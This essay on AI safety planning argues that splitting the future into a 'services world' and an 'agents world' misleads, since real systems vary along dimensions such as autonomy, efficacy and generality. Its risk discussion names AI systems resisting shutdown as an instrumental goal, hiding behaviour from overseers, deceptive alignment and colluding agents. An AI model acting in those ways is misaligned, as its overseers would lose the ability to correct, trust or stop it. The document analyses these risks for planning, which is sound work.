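# Services, agents and the degrees between them: how a two-way split can mislead AI safety planning

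## What are the services world and the agents world, and why plan for both?

The services world and the agents world are two pictures of what advanced AI could look like. In the services world, AI does an ever wider range of jobs, but each job ends when the system delivers what someone asked for, such as a translation or an aircraft design, and people decide what to do next. In the agents world, AI systems pursue open-ended goals over long periods and choose their own steps, and people may find them hard to correct or stop. Writers on AI safety use the contrast because the two pictures suggest different dangers and so different research. The first concern is how people use the systems if we expect services, and what the systems themselves do if we expect agents.

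Nobody knows which picture is more accurate, so the natural response is to prepare for both. Whether that is a good use of money and talent depends on how well the two pictures fit the systems people build.

### The basic terms

An *AI service* is a system that delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded resources and time. For example, a phone app that translates a menu takes in text, returns the translation a second later, and leaves nothing running. The idea comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

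An *AI agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. In a self-driving taxi, for example, the passenger gives an address and the car chooses every turn, stop and lane change.

Many current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. On its own, the model can only respond with text. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. In an email assistant, the scaffold lets the model search the inbox, save a note, look at the result and take another step.

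An *orchestrated workflow* runs several model calls and tools in an order that code fixes or a model partly chooses. For example, an online shop might use one model call to sort each complaint, a database lookup to find the customer's order, and another model call to draft a reply, which an employee then sends.

Developers disagree about what counts as an agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He makes this complaint in a note recommending *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide uses "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. It calls both "agentic systems".

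A system can be both a service and an agent, because "service" describes what the customer gets and "agent" describes how the system provides it. The taxi delivers a bounded result, one ride, and also picks its own actions. The alternative to the services world is therefore narrower than agency in general. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum that hosted much of the debate, contrasts services with "agentic AGI". This is artificial general intelligence (a system able to do more or less any mental task a person can) that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Neither the taxi nor the email assistant does that.

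### Drexler's model

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with earlier studies of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), which had mostly imagined a single rational agent that improves itself and then acts on the world. He thought this picture was an abstraction from human decision makers, the only intelligent systems anyone knew at the time. He proposed looking instead at how engineers produce AI.

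They produce it through research and development, which consists of tasks: devising training methods, searching for better network designs, building benchmarks, designing chips. If AI gradually automates human tasks, it will gradually automate AI research too. Each advance could then help produce the next, perhaps very fast, through improvements across a whole base of tools and methods, without any system rewriting its own code. There were already small examples in 2018, when Drexler noted in a talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that automated systems had begun to beat human designers at putting together neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI.

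Drexler argues that a collection of specialised AI services can have general ability even if no single service does. Developing a new service is also a task, so a collection with a service that does this can extend itself to whatever people ask for next, including tasks that no existing service covers. He called such a collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, where "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

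His favourite example is translation. A superb translator of chemistry textbooks and novels would need to know a lot of chemistry, history and human psychology. It could know more about these subjects than any person and still do nothing except turn one string of characters into another. Developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will focus its computation on the text it is translating, since any other computation is wasted.

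The safety argument follows from that last point. Theorists of AI agents worry about convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, that would help with almost any open-ended goal. Drexler argued that pursuing such aims would only make a system worse at its job if that job is to deliver a limited result quickly and cheaply. He added that developers can separate learning from use. They can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, test it and then release it, so the customer's copy need not change itself.

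This is a good argument that high ability does not require open-ended goals, but a weaker one that people won't build systems with such goals. Drexler believed that competition gives decision makers little reason to hand over strategic choices. That is a claim about incentives, and it could be wrong even if everything he says about translation is right.

The model describes how firms were developing AI, but he also used it to recommend that they continue that way, which he thought was safer. This complicates any plan that treats the services world as one of two possible outcomes that nobody controls. If developers can partly choose which world they get, some safety money might go into influencing that choice as well as preparing for the result.

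### Agents inside the services model

Drexler's account of the future includes agents. He expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world. His abstract calls agents "a class of service-providing products", and his preface calls agency "optional". Asked in the 2018 talk when a service becomes an agent, he replied that many services already are agents, starting with autonomous vehicles, and that a spectrum runs from there to systems increasingly able to plan and act on their plans. He claimed that agents would be products of an advanced AI industry, mostly with bounded jobs, rather than what drives it.

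Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) also describes the model as one in which services may or may not be agents, and no entity optimises extremely hard.

Drexler did not rule out dangerous agents either. He warned that advanced services could help someone build the kind of general, self-modifying agent that earlier writers feared, and he singled out one hard case, systems told to make as much money as possible. He also thought that bounded services in combination might start to behave like an agent nobody had intended, and said this was worth studying because there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

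His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps this structure and updates the examples. He says that systems built from several components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows mostly organise behaviour around tasks. Unified entities that learn, act and pursue goals "may be developed", but he does not think today's systems are of this kind. He is assessing his own model here, so his assessment needs checking against the systems themselves.

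So Drexler, the person most responsible for the services picture, treats the boundary between services and agents as gradual. The sharp split between a services world and an agents world is a simplification for planning. A rough division that helps funders decide where to look may be more useful than a detailed one that nobody can use, but the split still needs its own defence because Drexler's argument does not provide one.

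### Portfolios and hedging

A *safety portfolio* is the division of money and people among kinds of AI safety work. Hedging means funding work that would be useful in several possible futures and accepting that some of it will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Planning for both worlds makes sense when nobody knows which will come and each extra million spent on a field does less good than the last. If returns stayed constant, uncertainty alone would not justify a hedge. A funder who wanted the greatest expected benefit should then work out whether safety work on agents or on services offers more per million, allowing for the odds that each world arrives, and give that cause everything. But returns diminish, because the first few researchers on a neglected problem can pick the most promising questions, while the hundredth has to look harder for something useful to do. Past some point, the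 next million does more good when spent on the less likely world, because so few people are working on it.

A *two-scenario plan* applies this to the services world and the agents world. The planner assigns each world a probability, lists the work that would help in each, and divides the budget accordingly.

The case for spreading safety research across different assumptions is older than Drexler's report. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knows the design or objectives of future AI systems. Some of the work may prove useless, but somebody is more likely to be right. She judged a line of research by whether it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and so defended the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research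 Institute, a research group in Berkeley, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also urged grantmakers to keep diversifying, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

One of Krakovna's dimensions, modularity, comes close to the contrast between services and agents. She described it as ranging from end-to-end systems, which developers train as a whole, to systems of many separately trained parts with particular jobs. Modularity lets safety researchers limit what each part can do and set some parts to check others. She placed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work at the unified-agent end, found that Drexler had done most of the exploring at the modular end, and wanted more people to work on modular systems.

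Krakovna's essay supports hedging, but it gives less support to a plan with only two scenarios. She treated modularity as a range and assigned no probabilities to its ends. She also listed *medium* similarity between present and future AI systems among the neglected assumptions, so she had already noticed that a field can focus on the ends of a scale and neglect the middle. Modularity also differs from autonomy. It concerns how developers put a system together, and a system of many separate parts could run for weeks without human approval.

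### Which work belongs to which world

The table below sorts the main kinds of safety work by the world in which people usually expect them to be useful. A dash means that people don't usually include that work when they argue for preparing for that world.

| Safety work | Services world | Agents world | In both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | People turn capable services on victims | People turn capable agents on victims | Yes |
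| Limiting structural harm, such as lost jobs, addictive products and arms races | Cheap services spread quickly through markets and armies | — | |
| Preventing failures between systems | Services that work alone go wrong in combination | Agents collude, or set each other off | Yes |
| Preventing goal misdirection | A badly stated task gives a harmful result | A system follows the wrong goal through many steps | Yes |
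| Detecting deception | — | A system hides its behaviour from its overseers | |
| Preventing loss of control | — | People cannot correct the system or switch it off | |

No single work lays out the two columns like this. Most of the services column comes from Drexler, who named criminal use, destabilising military applications, economic disruption and products that please the people they harm. In his talk, he called instability the greatest AI threat of the following ten to twenty years. The agents column holds the traditional worries about superintelligence.

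Some of the placings are open to dispute, especially the dashes. Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, so loss of control is an indirect concern in his world too. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he lists deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, among the remaining risks. He regards it as a problem for engineering and governance, not an inevitable result of high capability.

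Even with the conventional placement, half of the rows belong to both worlds. Which world a planner thinks more likely matters much less for the work in those rows, so a two-scenario plan mainly affects the other half.

Drexler's and Krakovna's essays and reports document a way of thinking, not a budget with separate accounts for services and agents. Drexler comes closest to an allocation when he remarks in his conclusions that agent-oriented and service-oriented safety studies each have something to contribute, but he doesn't assign shares. People who survey the field for funders can also divide it quite differently. Rethink Priorities' *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* introduces a review by Michael Dickens of 34 areas of interest, in which he identified 77 organisations. The aim was to find where the next dollar or full-time worker would reduce risk most.

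The two-scenario plan is best understood as a simplified version of a way of thinking that could influence budgets even if no budget mentions it. The argument against it also combines ideas from separate literatures, on autonomy, deployed systems and AI risk. According to this argument, real AI systems differ by degree along several dimensions, so a plan built around two pure worlds may direct funding to the extremes and neglect the systems in between. The plan could still be the better guide if danger rises sharply at some threshold of autonomy, or if the systems in between are only a brief stage on the way to full agents.

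## What varies by degree between a service and an agent?

A system can be more or less of an agent, and it can become more of one in several different ways. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made this point when, by their account, highly agentic systems had not yet come into wide public use. They avoided a yes-or-no definition because so many disciplines use the word "agency" differently. Instead, they listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

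- *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its decisions depend on one another, or look ahead, over a long period.

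Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a student types the queries, opens the papers, decides which ones matter and writes up the notes. With a more agentic system, the student names a topic and the system searches, selects and compiles. Underspecification is much greater with the second system, because the student no longer explains how to find the papers. Directness of impact is about the same, since the review has no effect until somebody reads it.

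Chan and colleagues used the word "agency" to acknowledge that developers do not fully control what their systems do, but they insisted that people remain responsible for any harm those systems cause. They also distinguished agency from autonomy. A machine can need almost no supervision and have almost no influence beyond its own workstation. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product they are making, so the paper describes them as autonomous without agency. Because the paper treats agency as a matter of degree, "very little agency" would have been more consistent.

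### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the fullest scheme of this kind in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each property has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A system's levels on all four make up its *agentic profile*.

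Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Generality is the range of tasks and subjects a system can handle.

Goal complexity is harder to define. Turning off a light is a simpler goal than choosing the right interest rate for a country. The paper compares this difference to the size of a maze, which depends on the number of steps to the exit, the number of choices at each junction, and whether some paths have to be walked at the same time. Goals also become more complex when a system has to trade one aim against another, as when a search drone has to cover a wide area without running down its battery. One practical way to estimate goal complexity is by the length of the tasks a system can reliably finish, compared with the time people need for the same tasks.

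The table below gives the levels for these three dimensions in simplified form.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Automates one task while a person directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
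| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several fields that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the others | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most fields of human mental work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Generates goals of its own and interprets vague ones | Does every mental task a person can |

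Efficacy is how much a system can change in its environment, given its tools and permissions. A program that recommends trades has less of it than a program that places them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy by combining how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system may only observe, make small changes that are local and temporary, make substantial and lasting changes, or be able to change nearly everything. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it moves real objects itself, and the results may be irreversible.

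| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A system that only observes always scores 0. Otherwise the score starts at 1 and rises by one for each step down or to the right. A program with almost total control of a simulated world therefore scores 3, as does a robot that can make only small, local changes in the real world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this as a rule of thumb. They accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

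A more awkward gap is that the matrix has no column for live computer systems. An agent that transfers money or deletes a company's files moves no physical object and needs no person to carry out its decision. This case is common because language-model agents do much of their work through software. The problem arises with Claude, which the paper places mainly in the mediated column while noting that Claude can also act more directly by sending commands to other programs.

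### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems to show how the scheme works: AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model with tools such as control of a web browser; and Waymo, a self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
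| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo gets the highest score for autonomy because it drives without human control and asks for remote help only in unusual cases. It scores well on efficacy because it moves through real traffic. But it scores lower than both language models on generality because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 can only write text, but it gets some credit for efficacy because its answers influence what people think and decide.

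Some of these scores could easily have been different. The paper gives AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because it cannot change the rules of the game or affect anything except who wins. But AlphaGo has complete mastery of its simulated board, which might suggest comprehensive impact and a score of 3. Both scores are reasonable, and they are two levels apart on a six-level scale.

A model's profile can also change greatly when a developer connects it to more tools, gives it memory or moves it into a riskier environment. A safety assessment of the model alone can therefore go out of date even if no one retrains the model.

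The agents world from the first section scores high on all four dimensions. The services world doesn't score low on all four, because Drexler's collection of services is extremely general as a whole and a single service can have large effects. His services differ from the agents mainly in autonomy and goal complexity. A plan that compares only these two worlds leaves out other systems that score high on some dimensions and low on others.

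### Who decides how autonomous a system is?

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy doesn't simply follow from a model's capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and divide it into five levels according to the user's role.

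They illustrate the levels with one agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer throughout. A user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- The user is an *operator* if they plan the work themselves. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.
- The user is a *collaborator* if both sides plan and carry out the work. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take back any task at any point.
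- The user is a *consultant* if the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- The user is an *approver* if the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something that requires permission.
- The user is an *observer* if they can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

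The agent's ability stays the same from the first role to the last. A developer can make a very capable agent check with its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. If this is right, better models do not automatically bring about the agents world, and systems can move quickly along the scale in either direction, since a company can add or remove an approval step without a new model.

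*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil with two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers first assess the agent's ability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may consider. They then choose a level at or below that maximum, depending on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. The paper compares agents to employees, who may know how to do something and still need a manager's signature. The company applied the scheme to its own data engineering agent and deliberately gave the agent less autonomy than its abilities would have permitted.

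Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish at a chosen success rate. By this definition, autonomy rises whenever the agent gets better at hard tasks, even if its developer doesn't change the rules about when it has to ask.

Feng and colleagues do not fully separate the two ideas either. To measure autonomy, they propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then increasing user involvement until it reaches a passing score. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But an agent might need help because its developer designed it to ask, or because it isn't good enough to work alone, and its level could reflect either.

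Planners need to know both how much autonomy a system is permitted and how much it is capable of. The permitted level describes what the system will do in normal use, while its ability indicates what could happen if someone removed the restrictions. Forecasts about "autonomous AI" often can't be compared because they don't specify which of these they cover.

### Two systems that cannot be ranked

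Suppose a company's accounts department uses the same language model in two systems. The first reads every incoming invoice overnight, decides which ones look suspicious, searches old records for more on them, and leaves a list for the morning. Nobody supervises it, but it can't change a record or move money. The second can pay any invoice from the company's bank account, but a clerk has to approve each payment.

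The invoice reader has more autonomy and the payment system has more efficacy, so which one is more of an agent depends on whether the phrase means "more independent" or "more able to change things". There is no neutral way to place both on a single line from service to agent, because that requires deciding how to weigh autonomy against efficacy.

The two systems also fail in different ways, so spending on remedies for one does little to make the other safer. The invoice reader could miss a fraud for months because nobody checks its work, and the remedy is regular audits. The payment system could send a large sum to a thief because a tired clerk clicked "approve". A payment limit, a delay or a second signature would address that.

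Feng and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. One agent can use only a calculator but works continuously in the background without supervision. Another has many tools and regularly asks its user for feedback. They say the first has high autonomy and low agency, and the second has the reverse. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, this capacity depends on the agent's tools, so it is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy.

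Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add five levels of agency to the five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues, making a map with two axes. At the lowest level of agency, a system can only reason about material that someone gives it. The next three levels allow it, in turn, to use safe internal tools, read outside sources, and make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At the highest level, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final entries in an official record.

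Their map includes a "Supertool", which can take powerful and often irreversible actions but does nothing until a person triggers each step, and an "Autonomous Monitor", which scans new legislation and posts briefings without supervision but cannot alter any record. They consider both designs workable for public authorities and other regulated bodies. They think a system that is low on both axes isn't much use, and one that is high on both is currently the hardest to deploy because of errors and legal requirements.

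This is a problem for the single line, which runs from low autonomy and efficacy to high autonomy and efficacy. If Safin and Balta are right, the most workable designs lie away from that line. They reason that people have fewer chances to correct a system that acts alone, so its developers should give it less power to do damage. Their advice is for regulated settings, and they support it with a sketch and some worked examples but no survey of what developers build. Firms in less regulated markets may well increase autonomy and efficacy together. If most do, the single line will be a better summary than this argument suggests.

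Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for four systems lead to a similar result. One system clearly ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that test, Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, neither system ranks above the other. Waymo scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, for example, but lower on generality. Four systems chosen as illustrations can't establish how common this is, but they show that it happens with real systems.

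Planners can rank systems by expected harm, and for some decisions they should. But that ranking measures danger, which a system's position between service and agent doesn't determine. To estimate expected harm, a planner would need to know what the system can affect, who checks it and how much harm a mistake would do, and so would still have to assess the separate dimensions. Two systems with the same expected harm could also need completely different safeguards, as the invoice reader and the payment system might.

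### Levels are ranks, not measurements

Because the levels are numbered, readers may add up each system's four scores. The totals are 14 for Waymo, 13 for Claude, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 7 for AlphaGo, and they look like the single ranking that the profiles were supposed to rule out.

The sum means very little, because the numbers only put the levels in order and don't measure the gaps between them. The generality levels could equally be numbered 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 without changing their order or definitions. Claude's total would then be 15 and Waymo's would still be 14, so relabelling alone would reverse their ranking. The efficacy matrix has the same weakness, since it treats one step of extra impact as equal to one step towards a more serious environment.

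The steps between levels on a single scale can also differ. When a system moves from level 1 to level 2 of autonomy, it automates a few more tasks while a person stays engaged, but when it moves from level 4 to level 5, people lose control of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want, and it cannot affect anything outside a contained setting.

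A step up the scale sometimes changes the risk very little. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself while its user only observes, and another that fails alone but succeeds once its user clicks "approve". A company's safety test might classify only the first as dangerous, even though the two pose similar practical risks. Scales like these can't show whether danger rises smoothly or jumps at some level, because the labels would be the same either way.

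Ranks are still good enough for some purposes, such as stating where the cutoff for a list is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses the collaborator level from Feng and colleagues as part of its test for inclusion. That cutoff is sensible for a catalogue, but it doesn't follow that systems just above it need different safety research from those just below it.

Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Their list leaves out generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include, but covers learning, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale. Researchers also treat reversibility differently. Zheng and colleagues build it into their autonomy levels,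 so that an agent at the middle level may act without approval only if someone can undo the action or limit the damage. Safin and Balta object to this kind of mixing, because whether a person has to approve a payment is a matter of autonomy, but whether anyone can get the money back depends on the payment. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, avoids the problem by listing the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy as separate risk factors.

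Schemes that share an idea can still score systems differently. Safin and Balta put a system that only reads outside sources at level 3 out of 5, because they count what a system can find out as well as what it can change. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, a system that can only observe gets a 0. These differences don't justify going back to a single line, since all these schemes have more than one dimension, but planners should be wary of treating any one set of levels as a settled measurement.

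### Does agency depend on who is looking?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises a more radical doubt about the split between services and agents. It argues that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first choosing a frame of reference, meaning a set of decisions about what to count.

They start from a common philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They then argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

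Goals are the clearest example of a property that depends on how an observer describes a system. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants the room at that temperature, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. Most people would reject both descriptions, but they need some further principle to do so. Similarly, a program that follows a fixed rule for turning inputs into actions adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means changing the rule. Whether a system is the source of its own actions also depends on which causes the observer includes in their model of the situation.

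Where we draw the system's boundary matters most in practice. Two people can classify the email assistant from the first section differently without either making a factual mistake. It looks something like a service to someone who draws the boundary around the language model alone, and something like an agent to someone who includes the scaffold.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say they have no formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame and call the choices arbitrary, but "arbitrary" seems too strong, because some frames are more useful than others for a given purpose. The paper itself mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us understand it. For example, treating a rock as if it wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what gravity already explains, but treating a chess program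 as if it wants to win helps us predict its next move.

An estimate such as "a 60 per cent chance of the agents world" is incomplete until the forecaster explains what counts as an agent and where its boundary lies, because two forecasters could expect the same systems and still give very different numbers. Anyone who compares the autonomy of two products should also draw the boundary the same way for both, either including or excluding the scaffold.

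A payment system that sends money to a thief causes the same loss whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Once a planner has drawn a boundary around the system, they can check which accounts it can use, which actions need approval and how long it runs unattended, without deciding whether it has goals in any deeper sense.

Frame-dependence also doesn't prove that agency comes in degrees. The account that Abel and colleagues start from treats agency as all or nothing, so a system that lacks any one of the four conditions isn't an agent. They leave room for a graded version but don't develop one. A defender of the two-way split could therefore choose a frame, apply it consistently and get a sharp line between agents and everything else. They would still have to show that systems on one side are dangerous in a way that systems on the other are not.

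## Do the AI systems in use fall into two groups?

AI systems vary along all these dimensions, but planners can still use the two-way split if the systems in use form two clear groups without too many in between. Dogs and cats also vary by degree in size, speed and friendliness, yet people easily tell them apart.

### One refund, five designs

A customer tells an online shop that a £30 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The shop could use a language model to handle the request in at least five ways.

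The simplest is a *single model call*. An employee pastes the message into a chatbot, which drafts a reply. The employee looks up the order, decides whether to pay, and edits and sends the reply.

In a *fixed chain*, code takes every message through the same steps. One model call picks out the order number, a database lookup finds the purchase, and a line of code checks that it is less than 30 days old and cost under £50. If so, the code pays the customer, and another model call writes to them. The model does not choose the order of the steps, but money now leaves the shop's account without anyone looking at the case.

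A *routed chain* begins with a model call that classifies the message as damaged goods, late delivery, change of mind or suspected fraud. Each category has its own fixed steps. The model's judgement now matters more, because if it mistakes an honest customer for a fraudster, the customer will be asked for proof instead of getting a refund. But the model can only choose among four paths that a programmer wrote.

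In a *supervised loop*, the model gets some tools and an instruction to resolve the complaint. It might ask for a photo, check the courier's records or search for earlier complaints about the same kettle. It looks at each result before choosing the next step, so nobody can list the steps in advance. If the model chooses a refund, an employee has to approve the payment.

Finally, a *long-running manager* watches the inbox for months and hands cases to other models. It pays small refunds without asking for approval. When it finds that the same kettle keeps breaking, it takes the kettle off sale and writes to the supplier. The shop's owner reads a weekly summary.

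| Design | What the model chooses | What the system can do without approval | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | The wording of a draft | Nothing | Before every reply |
| Fixed chain | The wording of a reply | Pay refunds under £50 | After a complaint or an audit |
| Routed chain | One of four paths | Pay refunds under £50 | After a complaint or an audit |
| Supervised loop | Every step | Investigate and write to the customer | Before every payment |
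| Long-running manager | Every step, and what to delegate | Pay refunds under £50 and change what is on sale | Once a week |

The model's discretion increases down the table, but human supervision doesn't decrease in the same order. The fixed chain pays refunds by itself, while the much more flexible supervised loop can't pay anyone.

In a 2024 guide for Anthropic, Schluntz and Zhang distinguished workflows from agents. Their distinction would put the line between the routed chain and the supervised loop, where the model starts to choose the path. Refund requests appear on both sides of that line. The guide gives sorting them into the right process as an example of a workflow, and customer support that can issue refunds as an example of a promising use for agents.

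The distinction between workflows and agents is useful to developers because workflows are more predictable, while agents can handle jobs whose steps nobody can foresee. Agents also cost more, and their errors build on one another. But a safety planner can't use the distinction to determine how closely people supervise a system, since in this example the workflow spends money unsupervised and the agent needs a signature.

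The line between the two groups is also blurry. In the guide, one kind of workflow has a central model that breaks a job into subtasks nobody specified beforehand and delegates them to other models. The long-running manager does the same when it hands out cases. Schluntz and Zhang also encourage developers to combine the guide's patterns, so the shop could send cheap kettles through the fixed chain and disputed ones to the supervised loop within one product.

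### How long do systems work before a person steps in?

If AI systems fell into two groups, a chart of how long each one works alone should have two peaks, one for quick jobs and one for long runs, with few systems in between.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes (about sixty times the median) in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

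These figures suggest one large cluster of short turns with a long tail. There could still be a small second peak in that tail, because a few percentiles don't show the full distribution. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and several copies working at once can shorten a turn even though the system is doing more by itself.

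Counting steps avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems that had reached production or a pilot. Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 47% take fewer than five and 68% take at most ten. About a fifth therefore take between five and ten steps, and about a third take more. Again there is no obvious gap, although bands this wide could hide one.

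The percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on the 68%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through agent conferences, an online course and their own networks. They describe their results as evidence of how developers approach the job, not as fixed estimates of how common each design is. People who answer a survey about agents are also unlikely to report a single model call or a simple fixed chain, so the least agent-like systems are probably missing.

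Pan and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, and these interviews give more information about systems that fall between the two groups. Sixteen of the 20 used structured workflows. One of these prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Code fixes this order, but the model decides on its own what to do within each step, so the system is hard to place on either side of the 2024 distinction. Only one of the 20 explored freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict checks on its changes.

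More recent figures for coding are similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

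When a person mostly decides what the result should be and an AI system mostly decides how to produce it, the system could be called a service because the person does most of the planning, or an agent because it handles most of the execution.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to over a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A twofold difference between such different ways of working looks more like a range than a jump from one kind of system to another.

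The largest gap in this study is at the autonomous end. The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns, and Anthropic says that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. An example of non-interactive use is a company starting Claude Code automatically every night. If there is a second group of highly independent systems, non-interactive use is a likely place to find it.

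### Who checks the work?

A system that takes a hundred steps may still have someone watching all of them. In Claude Code, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 past sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. The same product, with the same models available, therefore runs at different levels of autonomy depending on the user. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a choice and not simply a result of capability.

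Full auto-approval is a setting that a user either turns on or leaves off, so by this measure coding sessions do come in two kinds. This is some of the better evidence for a two-way split. Average use of the setting rises gradually, as Anthropic says, but that could be because thousands of people turn it on at different times.

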